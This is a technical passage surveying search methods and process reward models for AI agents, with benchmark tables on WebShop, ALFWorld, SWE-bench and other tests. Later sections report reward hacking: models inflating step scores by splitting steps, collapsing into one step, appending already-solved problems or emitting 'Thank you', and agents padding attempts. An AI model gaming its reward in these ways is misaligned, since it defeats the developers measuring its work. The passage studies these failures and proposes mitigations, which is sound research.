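Suppose an agent has to email a landlord about a broken boiler. With best-of-eight over single actions, it drafts eight emails and sends one. With eight whole attempts, it may send eight emails, and picking the best trajectory afterwards doesn't unsend the other seven. Beam search and tree search can also send several, and restoring the agent's browser doesn't undo this.

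Purchases cause the same problem. Koh and colleagues cite placing an order as an example of a destructive action, and suggest training a classifier to stop the search from trying such actions. Without such a safeguard, only best-of-N over single actions suits tasks with permanent effects, and even then the chosen action may be a mistake. The other procedures suit simulations, sandboxes and tasks that mostly involve reading, such as GAIA questions, where developers can safely pick the best of eight attempts.

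*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) adapts tree search to websites where some actions are permanent. Before each action, simple rules flag most button clicks and the Enter key as possibly destructive, and the search postpones flagged actions. After each action, the program uses the network traffic to check whether the action sent or deleted data or only fetched it. Once an action has changed something permanently, the search discards the old tree and starts a new one from the current page. To return to an earlier page, it first replays the steps in a separate browser tab and gives up if a page no longer looks the same.

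Only about 37% of the flagged actions were destructive. The traffic check is more reliable, but it comes too late to prevent damage.

Going back to an earlier state can also reduce performance. Dihan and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on 155 tasks from WebArena-lite. The agent completed 54.8% of them when it proposed several actions without tree search, but only 51.6% with ordinary tree search. Adding special handling of destructive actions left the rate unchanged. Better rules for choosing the next action then raised it to 58.7%, and the cautious replay raised it to 60.0%. The full system completed eight more tasks than the agent without tree search, which is a small gain for the added complexity.

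### Sixteen candidates per step in ALFWorld

Choudhury tested best-of-16 over single actions with the 3-billion-parameter agent from each round of training. The percentages are success rates on 134 unseen games.

| Agent | One response per step | Best of 16 | Extra games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9% | 67.9% | 4 |
| After one round | 73.9% | 84.3% | 14 |
| After two rounds | 85.8% | 88.8% | 4 |
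| After three rounds | 88.1% | 91.0% | 4 |

Only the gain after one round is large. The last gain is four games (five more successes at finding and placing objects, minus one more failure at cleaning them) and could easily be chance.

The first agent may have gained little because its 16 proposals often included no good action. If the agent proposes the right action 1% of the time, 16 samples include it about 15% of the time. At 10%, they include it 81% of the time. A round of training can make good actions common enough for the reward model to find. But with InversePRM, the gains were similar before and after the first round (4.1 and 5.2 points), so the jump from 73.9% to 84.3% may not be typical.

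The later agents had less room to improve. Choudhury also suspects that they had begun to exploit errors in the reward model, which would make its highest score less reliable for choosing an action.

### Wider beams in WebShop

Xi and colleagues tested beam search with agents of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The next table gives WebShop success rates for three beam sizes, where 8×8 means eight attempts with eight proposed actions each. Without search, the agents trained by imitation scored 30.5% and 46.0%.

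| Reward model | 0.5 billion, 2×2 | 0.5 billion, 4×4 | 0.5 billion, 8×8 | 3 billion, 2×2 | 3 billion, 4×4 | 3 billion, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 19.5% | 18.5% | 8.0% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Step model, final reward copied to every step | 30.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| Xi and colleagues' process reward model | 30.5% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

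With the outcome model, widening the search lowered the smaller agent's success from 19.5% to 8.0%. A likely reason is that the outcome model was trained on complete attempts, while beam search uses it to rank unfinished ones. A wider search can magnify the errors of a poor reward model because each round of the 8×8 search picks from 64 actions instead of four, which gives it many more chances to pick one that the model overrates.

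With the larger agent, the process reward model beat the outcome model by 19 points, a gap too large to be chance even with only 100 test tasks. It also led on TextCraft, by 56.7% to 43.3%. On BabyAI it scored 89.8, but the model trained on copied final rewards scored 89.1, so better labels made little difference there.

An 8×8 beam search needs about as many policy calls as 64 whole attempts. With the same process reward model and the larger agent, beam search scored 2 points higher on WebShop than choosing among 64 whole attempts (best-of-64), but 4.6 points lower on BabyAI. Its main advantage is that it carries out only an eighth as many actions.

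Choudhury calls beam search impractical for agents because they can't list future states in advance. This objection is weak for the deterministic environments Xi and colleagues use, but it applies to most live systems.

### Retries, trees and whole attempts

*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to use the same reward model. The training data came from a language model that explored the environment and then rewrote each instruction to match what the attempt had achieved. Changing some of the actions produced failed attempts for comparison. This required no human labels or environment rewards. The reward model has 3 billion parameters and scores whole attempts, so it is an outcome reward model, not a step-level one.

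The three methods were best-of-N over whole attempts, Monte Carlo tree search and Reflexion, which here retries until the predicted reward passes a threshold. Each could make up to ten attempts per task on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and up to 100 on Game of 24, a number puzzle. The table gives average scores across the three tests.

| Agent | Single attempt | Reflexion | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
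| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 37.5 | 43.5 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 28.9 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 19.5 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Phi, 3.8 billion parameters | 17.5 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

Tree search was best for three of the four agents, and Reflexion helped least for all of them. Chen and colleagues report that weaker agents gained more, and suggest this is because they make many poor attempts, which gives the reward model more to reject. The averages only partly support the finding that weaker agents gained more, because the largest agent gained 11.8 points from tree search and the smallest 12.5. However, much of the largest agent's gain came from the number puzzle. On WebShop and ScienceWorld alone, the two weakest agents gained most from tree search, about 14 and 15 points, but the 8-billion-parameter agent gained only about 2,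 compared with about 9 for the largest.

Koh and colleagues compared tree search with best-of-N over whole attempts on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena in which agents also have to understand images. A GPT-4o agent completed 24.5% of the tasks without search and 32.0% with a small tree search. Best-of-N with five attempts used roughly as much compute as the small tree search, and its success rate leveled off at about 30% after seven attempts. A larger tree search reached 37.0%.

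The quality of the scores mattered as much as the size of the search. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each state 20 times and averaged the results. The larger search completed 28.5% of tasks with a single judgment per state and 43.5% with the true reward.

### Rubric scores for software repair

In software repair, every action can involve running tests, so carrying out many complete attempts is slow. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, therefore score actions before running them. For each reported bug, a model writes a rubric that covers, for example, which files and functions probably matter, what kind of edit to expect and whether the agent repeats failed checks. A reward model learns to apply such rubrics from comparisons between complete attempts. While the agent runs, this model scores the attempt so far with each proposed action added to it. The scores change the probabilities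 from which the agent chooses:

$$q(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta u(a)}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the score and $\beta$ sets its influence. Choudhury's training objective has an optimal policy of the same form (with $1/\beta$ in place of $\beta$), so this guidance resembles a training update that lasts only one step. In the fastest version, the agent runs the action with the highest score.

The next table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench issues. "Parallel attempts" means sampling several complete attempts and choosing one.

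| Agent and method | Issues resolved | Minutes per issue | Environment executions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, single attempt | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
| 4 billion parameters, parallel attempts | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
| 4 billion parameters, rubric guidance | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30 billion parameters, single attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| 30 billion parameters, parallel attempts | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
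| 30 billion parameters, rubric guidance | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

With rubric guidance, the larger agent resolved 7.7 percentage points more issues than in a single attempt. It resolved only 1.3 points more than with parallel attempts, a difference of six or seven issues that could be chance. The stronger argument for guidance is that it took 43% less time than parallel attempts and about a third as many executions. It still used more executions than a single attempt (128 versus 70), so the guided agent must have made longer attempts or explored more than one branch.

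The smaller agent gained only 1.8 points, the opposite of the pattern in *ARMAP*. It may rarely have proposed a correct fix, in which case choosing better among its proposals would have had little effect. Han and colleagues also used the rubric scores in reinforcement learning. Compared with training on test results alone, this raised the share of issues resolved by 2.7 points for the smaller agent and 2.4 for the larger one.

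### What the same budget buys

Han and colleagues estimate the cost of parallel attempts and of step-level guidance as

$$C_{\text{parallel}} \approx NT(c_\pi + c_{\text{env}}) + Nc_v \qquad\qquad C_{\text{guided}} \approx T(Kc_\pi + Kc_g + Bc_{\text{env}})$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of attempts, $K$ the number of actions proposed per step and $B$ the number carried out. The other terms are the costs of one policy call ($c_\pi$), one environment step ($c_{\text{env}}$), scoring one whole attempt ($c_v$) and scoring one action ($c_g$).

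In a hypothetical ten-step task, a policy call might take 1 unit and a scorer call 0.2, because the scorer has a long input but a short output. An environment step might take 0.1 in a fast text game and 5 in a slow system that runs tests.

| Procedure | Policy calls | Scorer calls | Environment steps | Cost, fast environment | Cost, slow environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 10 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 60 |
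| Best of eight actions at each step | 80 | 80 | 10 | 97 | 146 |
| Best of eight whole attempts | 80 | 8 | 80 | 90 | 482 |
| Beam search, four attempts with two proposals each | 80 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 296 |
| Tree search, eight attempts | 45 | 8 | 45 | 51 | 272 |

The last row applies when seven of the eight attempts branch off halfway through an earlier one and developers can restore saved states. If they have to replay the earlier steps instead, the search takes 80 environment steps and a total of 447 units in the slow environment. Choosing among actions takes about as many units as choosing among whole attempts in the fast environment, but less than a third as many in the slow one.

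The same budget could instead go toward running a larger model. With eight times as many parameters, each policy call takes roughly 8 units, so a single attempt takes 81 units in the fast environment and 130 in the slow one. Both totals are lower than those for choosing the best of eight actions.

Ten attempts by an 8-billion-parameter agent take about as much compute as one by a 70-billion-parameter agent, so Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. On ScienceWorld, the smaller agent averaged 31.9 with best-of-N, while the larger one averaged 56.2 with a single attempt. On WebShop, the smaller agent scored higher, 59.3 to 50.4, but it already scored 57.7 without search. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter reward model with a 13-billion-parameter one raised the larger agent's score on ScienceWorld's seen tasks from 57.3 to 61.2, but slightly lowered the smaller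 agent's score.

Developers can also strengthen the policy by training it. In Choudhury's experiments, the first agent gained 3 points from best-of-16 and 9 points from a round of training with the same reward model. Best-of-16 also needed about 227 extra policy calls and 242 scorer calls on every task, whereas training is done only once. After the second round of training, the agent did slightly better without best-of-16 than the previous version had with it. Best-of-16 matched another round of training, to within one game, only after this second round. If developers can train the agent, it therefore makes sense to do that first and add best-of-N once further training brings little improvement.

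## Testing a reward model before relying on it

Training can magnify a reward model's mistakes, just as a wider beam search did in WebShop. Comparing the model's scores with human labels beforehand takes far less compute than a training run and exposes many weak models. But a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four measures

Step accuracy is the share of steps that the reward model labels as people do. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the model and people mark the same step as the first wrong one, or both mark no step as wrong. Pairwise accuracy is the share of cases in which the model scores the right action above a wrong one in the same state. Selection gain is the rise in the agent's success rate when the reward model chooses among the agent's actions or attempts.

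Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to Thursday, but company policy forbids changes to this type of ticket. The agent misreads the policy at step 3 and never corrects the mistake. AgentProcessBench's error-propagation rule counts every later step that depends on the mistake as wrong too.

| Step | Human label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks for the booking number | +1 | +1 | +1 |
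| 2. Looks up the booking | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3. Promises that the ticket can be changed | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4. Searches Thursday's flights | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 5. Offers two flights | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6. Asks the customer to confirm one | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Changes the booking | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8. Reports the change | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Judge A matches seven of the eight labels (88% step accuracy) but misses the first error, which Judge B finds despite matching only five (63%). An agent trained on A's labels would be rewarded for making the promise that ruined the attempt.

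Judge A is only one step late, which may reflect a different convention for which step to mark. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found a large gap between exact accuracy and accuracy within one step. The paper suggests that some models mark the observation that reveals an error, while human annotators mark the decision that caused it. Reporting both figures helps separate these cases from real mistakes.

Step accuracy can also look high because errors are rare. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 5,634 human-labeled steps by agents that operate computers. Only about 500 of the steps are errors, so a judge that calls every step correct would be right about 91% of the time. The paper therefore reports F1 on the errors, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are errors) with recall (the share of errors that the judge flags). The best judge had an F1 of 45.7%,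 with a recall of 43.0% and a precision of 48.7%, meaning that more than half of the steps it flagged were correct. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports the reliability of positive and negative verdicts separately, which is useful if a developer plans to act on only one kind.

First-error accuracy has a similar weakness, because a judge that never finds an error gets credit for every flawless trajectory. ProcessBench, a test of error location in mathematics, avoids this by using an F1 score. This score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026), so a judge that never finds an error scores zero.

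Pairwise accuracy can overstate how well a reward model would guide an agent that chooses among several actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses WebPRMBench, which, like WebRewardBench, compares one preferred action with four rejected ones. A model that ranks the preferred action above each rejected one 90% of the time would rank it above all four only 66% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

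### Twenty models on AgentProcessBench

AgentProcessBench, presented at the data-mining conference KDD 2026, applies the first two measures to the 1,000 human-labeled trajectories described earlier. Fan and colleagues had 20 models label each step +1, 0 or −1, all with the same instructions. The table shows seven of the models.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
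| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The two measures have a correlation of 0.90 across all 20 models, but they can still differ widely. On BFCL, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning labeled 77.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 40.8% of trajectories, much like Judge A.

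The best step accuracy, Gemini's 81.6%, is close to human performance. The original annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they had seen labels suggested by three language models. When a separate group labeled 100 of the trajectories without suggestions, its labels matched the final ones on 84% of steps. The paper gives no comparable human figure for identifying first errors.

The weaker results are worse than they look. The shares that Fan and colleagues report imply that roughly 63% of all steps are correct, which is also the step accuracy a judge would get by always answering +1. Eight of the 11 open models scored lower. On BFCL, the constant answer would score about 77%, and only three of the 20 models did better.

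Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two judges, one from Google and one open model. Both gave +1 too often. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the judges often gave them +1. It may become clear only later whether an exploratory search was useful, but the judges were instructed to use only the information available at the time. Accuracy also fell on the longest quarter of trajectories, by 4 to 13 points for step accuracy and 11 to 22 points for first-error accuracy.

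### Choosing among eight attempts on GAIA

Fan and colleagues then used five judges to choose one of eight attempts at each GAIA question under three rules. The outcome rule picks the first attempt that the judge rates successful. The step rule picks the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps. The combined rule keeps only the attempts rated successful and then compares their steps.

| Judge | Step accuracy on GAIA | Success, outcome rule | Success, step rule | Success, combined rule |
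|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 48.3% | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 53.1% | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 61.8% | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 60.2% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 73.8% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

(The paper calls these models generators in one table and step evaluators in another. It gives a single figure for perfect selection, which implies that they all judged the same attempts.)

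Perfect selection would have reached 77.4%, and taking the most common answer, which needs no judge, reached 49.1%. The combined rule beat the outcome rule with every judge, but the step rule alone did better than both with the first Qwen3 judge. These percentages are all multiples of 1/53, so the test apparently had 53 questions. The combined rule's best result, 64.2%, is therefore only four questions ahead of the outcome rule's best, 56.6%.

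A fourth rule, which used the number of steps scored +1 instead of the proportion, did worse than the step rule with all five judges. Counting favors long attempts, as does summing positive step rewards in training.

The advantage of the combined rule also depended on error propagation. When each step was rated independently, the DeepSeek judge with reasoning fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini fell from 58.5% to 52.8%, both below the outcome rule. DeepSeek without reasoning improved from 49.1% to 52.8%. Propagation makes an attempt look much worse after the judge flags an early mistake, which helps only if the mistake is real.

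### Right and wrong tool calls

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models choose between two tool calls. Almost 1,000 cases come from four existing benchmarks, and each case contains the history so far, a correct action and a plausible wrong one.

The wrong actions came from offline and online sampling. In offline sampling, a model sees the history of a reference solution and proposes the next action. If this differs from the reference action, it becomes the wrong option, and the history then continues along the reference solution, which isolates single mistakes. In online sampling, the model attempts the whole task by itself. If it fails, another model compares the attempt with the reference, finds the first wrong step and writes a correction. These cases include the messy histories that real agents produce.

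Either method can mislabel an action, because a task may have more than one good solution. Three language models therefore checked each pair, and people reviewed some of the pairs the models disagreed on. In a sample of 100 approved pairs, human judges agreed with 96.

The next table gives pairwise accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. ToolPRM is Li and colleagues' own 4-billion-parameter reward model. They trained it on other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox, but not on any from GTA or ToolTalk.

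| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| ToolPRM, trained by imitation | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
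| ToolPRM, trained with GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

ToolPRM has the highest average only because of BFCL. On the other three benchmarks, it averages 76.0%, compared with about 85% for Claude Haiku and GPT-5. Still, GRPO training raised its accuracy well above the original Qwen3 model's on both benchmarks it had not trained on, while imitation training lowered its accuracy on GTA by 25 points. Web-Shepherd scores close to chance, so its ability to judge web actions did not transfer to tool calls.

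The BFCL column is odd because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku, two of the three models that checked the pairs, did no better than guessing when they had to choose between the actions themselves. One possible reason is that, when checking the pairs, they were told which action was supposedly correct. Some BFCL cases also depend on details of a tool's specification, such as a copy command that works only within the current folder. A model could learn such details through training, but it could equally learn quirks in how the pairs were made.

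### Locating errors after training on outcomes

Step labels are expensive, so it would help if a judge could learn to find errors from outcome labels alone. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues tested this with TIPS, in which a model labels each step but is rewarded only for predicting the outcome. The next table shows how two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 changed after training on about 3,000 examples per field.

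| Measure | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on ProcessBench (mathematics) | 63.8 to 77.7 | 60.3 to 85.2 |
| First-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench | 42.5% to 45.0% | 43.7% to 49.1% |
| Correct mathematics answers when choosing from eight | 71.6% to 72.8% | 72.8% to 73.3% |

Error location improved by 14 and 25 points in mathematics but only by 2.5 and 5.4 points for agents. The contrast is large, although the two measures are not identical. Fan and colleagues attribute it to a weaker connection between steps and outcomes in agent tasks. To judge a mathematical answer, a model usually has to check each line. An agent may fail because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, even though no single step was clearly wrong.

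Their theory expresses this as a lower bound:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information that the judge's written reasoning $Z$ contains about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the model's internal representation $R$ contained before it began to reason. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the initial uncertainty about the outcome $D$, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate $P_e$. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even with every step label known.

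Suppose success and failure look equally likely before the model reasons, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the trained judge is wrong 10% of the time, which is 0.47 bits. If the step labels determine the outcome, as they nearly do in mathematics, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the labels. If the labels leave the outcome at 80–20 odds, the last term of the bound is 0.72 bits and the bound is negative. The judge might still learn to find errors, but its accuracy on outcomes no longer guarantees that it does.

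A judge can also learn a shortcut for predicting outcomes. An older 7-billion-parameter model quickly became better at predicting outcomes in mathematics, but its F1 on step errors peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter. A version that produced only labels gained 0.7 points on ProcessBench, while one that also wrote out its reasoning gained 13.9.

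### How well offline accuracy predicts gains in use

Offline tests are good at identifying reward models that are too weak to use. Li and colleagues had several models choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, and found a strong tendency for models with higher accuracy on ToolPRMBench to produce larger gains from selection. Models that scored below 50% often made the agent worse.

The tests are less reliable for ranking decent models. A judge can often tell that an attempt failed without knowing where it went wrong. On GAIA, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning selected better attempts than Gemini 3 Flash, although its accuracy at labeling steps was 14 points lower. With only 53 questions, that reversal could be chance. In mathematics, TIPS raised the reasoning model's F1 by 25 points but its selection accuracy by only half a point.

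A reward model that is good at selecting among attempts can still be unsuitable for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that score whole attempts at software repair. Using them to choose among attempts raised success by 4.7 and 4.5 points, respectively. Agents trained on the first model's scores improved steadily, but training on the second model's scores became unstable and collapsed.

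Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses every score. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds. One reward model gives the success 0.9 and each failure 0.1. Another gives the success 0.9 and the failures 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Selection picks the success with either model, but GRPO compares each score with the group's average, which is 0.65 for the second model, so the two failures scored 0.8 receive positive advantages.

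Shum and colleagues propose two further measures that detect this. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rate at each score level. The AUC of the two models differed by 0.095, and the first had about a third of the second's calibration error. In a later comparison on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an agent trained only on scores from a well-calibrated model succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% when the scores came from a poorly calibrated model that was about as good at selection.

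Two training studies give more encouraging results. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) reports that, of two reward models used to train search agents, the one with higher offline accuracy produced the better agent, though a comparison of only two models is weak evidence. Wan and colleagues found that adding step scores to a whole-attempt score raised success on presentation-editing tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%, even though their judges miss most step errors. They averaged the step scores over each attempt, so the judges' individual mistakes could partly cancel out. Their repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the gain is probably real, but not certain.

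### Checks to run on one's own tasks

Public benchmarks can narrow the choice of reward model, but the final test should use attempts by the agent that the model will score.

1. Have two people label about 100 recent attempts without seeing any model's labels. Their agreement is a realistic target. With 100 attempts, a first-error accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) used human step labels in this way to choose a judge, and found that smaller models were not yet good enough.
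2. Keep the test separate from the reward model's training data. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) warns that one part of WebPRMBench overlaps with the training data of two of the reward models it compares.
3. Calculate what a judge would score by calling every step correct, and report precision and recall for errors.
4. Break the results down by type of step and length of attempt. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, found that GPT-5 Mini was much worse at judging steps with tool calls than other steps.
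5. Confirm that complete attempts fit into the reward model's context. In Shum and colleagues' software tasks, a limit of 32,000 tokens allowed the model to score only 12.5% of attempts.
6. Before using the model for selection, sample eight attempts per task and compare its choices with random choice, the most common answer where there is one, and perfect selection. Then vary the number of attempts. Shum and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could choose worse as the number of candidates grew.
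7. Before using the model for training, measure calibration, and compare successes with failures on the same task. An AUC calculated over all tasks together can be high just because the model recognizes easy tasks, which doesn't help GRPO distinguish between attempts at the same one.

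## How training against step scores fails, and what prevents it

A reward model that passes offline tests can still ruin a training run, because as the agent learns from its scores, it starts to produce steps unlike those the reward model was trained on. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including steps the reward model overrates. DeepSeek cited this risk when it gave up on process rewards for R1. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at selecting answers, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

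### A rising score and a falling success rate

Choudhury recorded a clear case of this failure on ALFWorld, with a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts. After 400 updates, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the reward model's scores for the agent on validation data kept rising.

Choudhury names two possible causes. The agent may have moved too far from the policy that produced the reward model's data, or the reward model may have been trained on too few attempts to generalize. To try to detect the failure, Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising too. An ensemble reveals errors only when its members make different ones, and these models probably made the same errors because none had been trained on the behavior that later training produced.

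Measuring real success revealed the problem. In ALFWorld, a check on 134 tasks takes about 1% as many attempts as the reward model's training data, though Choudhury considers such measurement hard to scale. With 134 tasks, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 12-point fall is detectable. Detecting a 5-point fall would take about 500 tasks. The tasks used to decide when to stop training should be separate from those used for the final result.

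To limit the damage, AgentPRM keeps each new policy close to the previous one and retrains the reward model every round. Within a round, the success rate rose and then leveled off, which Choudhury attributes to over-optimization. It rose again after training switched to a new reward model. This supports retraining, although the new reward models were also trained on a larger number of successful attempts.

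### Splitting steps and merging them

A model can also raise its score by changing what counts as a step. The evidence here comes from mathematics, where the model decides where each step of its written solution begins and ends. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a reward model that judges each step and then the whole solution. One of their reward formulas was

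$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the reward model accepts the solution. The model learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps. If one step in five is wrong, the first term is 0.32. Splitting the four correct steps into 19 raises it to 0.38 without improving the mathematics. The reward climbed steadily during training, but this formula gave the lowest test accuracy of the four they tried.

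Another formula had the opposite effect and led the model to put whole solutions into a single step. In a solution with $K$ steps, each correct step earned $1/K$. The method then subtracted the average step reward across the group and added up the results. If that average is 0.1, a flawless ten-step solution earns 10 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0 before scaling, while a flawless one-step solution earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw the same collapse into one step when they subtracted an average for every step, and avoided it by computing the baseline over tokens instead.

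The models in *ScalePRM* also learned to append an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward unless the output contained exactly one answer with nothing after it. They discouraged splitting and merging with penalties on the steps themselves.

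The best formula gives no credit to wrong steps in accepted solutions and does not penalize correct steps in rejected ones. It averaged 44.0% on three tests, compared with 41.1% for the reward model's overall verdict alone and 38% for checking the final answer. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so three more correct answers on those two tests could account for the gain from step judgments.

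An agent's step normally ends when the environment responds, so merging steps is difficult, but padding an attempt with extra steps is still easy. An agent with one mistake in five steps can raise its share of good steps from 80% to 95% by adding 15 harmless lookups. Developers should therefore track the number of steps per attempt and be suspicious if it changes while the success rate does not.

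### When adding up step scores wrecks training

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with a reward model trained on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The reward model scored planning steps highly and faulty solution steps poorly, so the mathematics model learned to plan without solving anything. Training broke down at update 25, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by update 80. Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

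Their remedy replaces the sum with a minimum. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the worst of the $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score suits derivations, where one wrong line spoils the result however good the others are. The lowest score also can't rise just because a solution has more steps. With this scoring, training on step scores alone raised average accuracy to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for final-answer rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates.

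Training with step scores on every problem and final-answer rewards on a tenth of them gave 53.3%. This is 5 points higher than with final-answer rewards, but 4.5 of those points come from a single test, AMC, on which one problem is worth 2.5 points. Each figure also comes from the best saved checkpoint.

Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not stop it. At about update 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to write "Thank you" or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without accounting for the missing solution. Adding final-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this. However, in a run with doubled step scores, the answer checker marked some long, repetitive solutions correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

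### Does the minimum suit agents that recover?

Cheng and colleagues did not test agents, and their argument assumes that a mistake cannot be undone. In the earlier forum example, however, the agent clicks the wrong button, presses "back" and posts the comment. Suppose that in another attempt it gives up after the same click. The table shows the credit for the step after the click, calculated from the promise and progress scores in that example.

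| Step score | How scores combine | Presses "back", then posts | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Sum | +1.60 | 0 |
| Promise | Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Progress | Sum | +0.65 | −0.35 |
| Progress | Minimum | 0 | −0.35 |

With promise scores, taking the minimum gives pressing "back" no more credit than giving up. With progress scores, pressing "back" still earns more credit than giving up, but the gap shrinks from 1.00 to 0.35. The minimum also gives the useful login a credit of −0.20 because a worse step came later.

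The minimum therefore suits tasks in which a single error causes failure, such as deleting a file that the agent needs. Where agents can recover, summed progress scores are better. They follow potential-based shaping, so their total doesn't grow with the length of the attempt. If developers use the minimum for such an agent, they should add an outcome reward so that successful recoveries still receive credit.

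### Rewards for routine tool calls

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) reports that plausible step rewards made airline customer service agents worse. The first design gave a reward of 1 for a tool call that matched the reference solution, 0.3 for any lookup and 0.1 for other changes to the database. The table gives success rates on 50 tasks from tau2-Bench, with four attempts at each.

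| Training | 30 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| First step rewards | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Calibrated step rewards | 69.5% | 66.7% |

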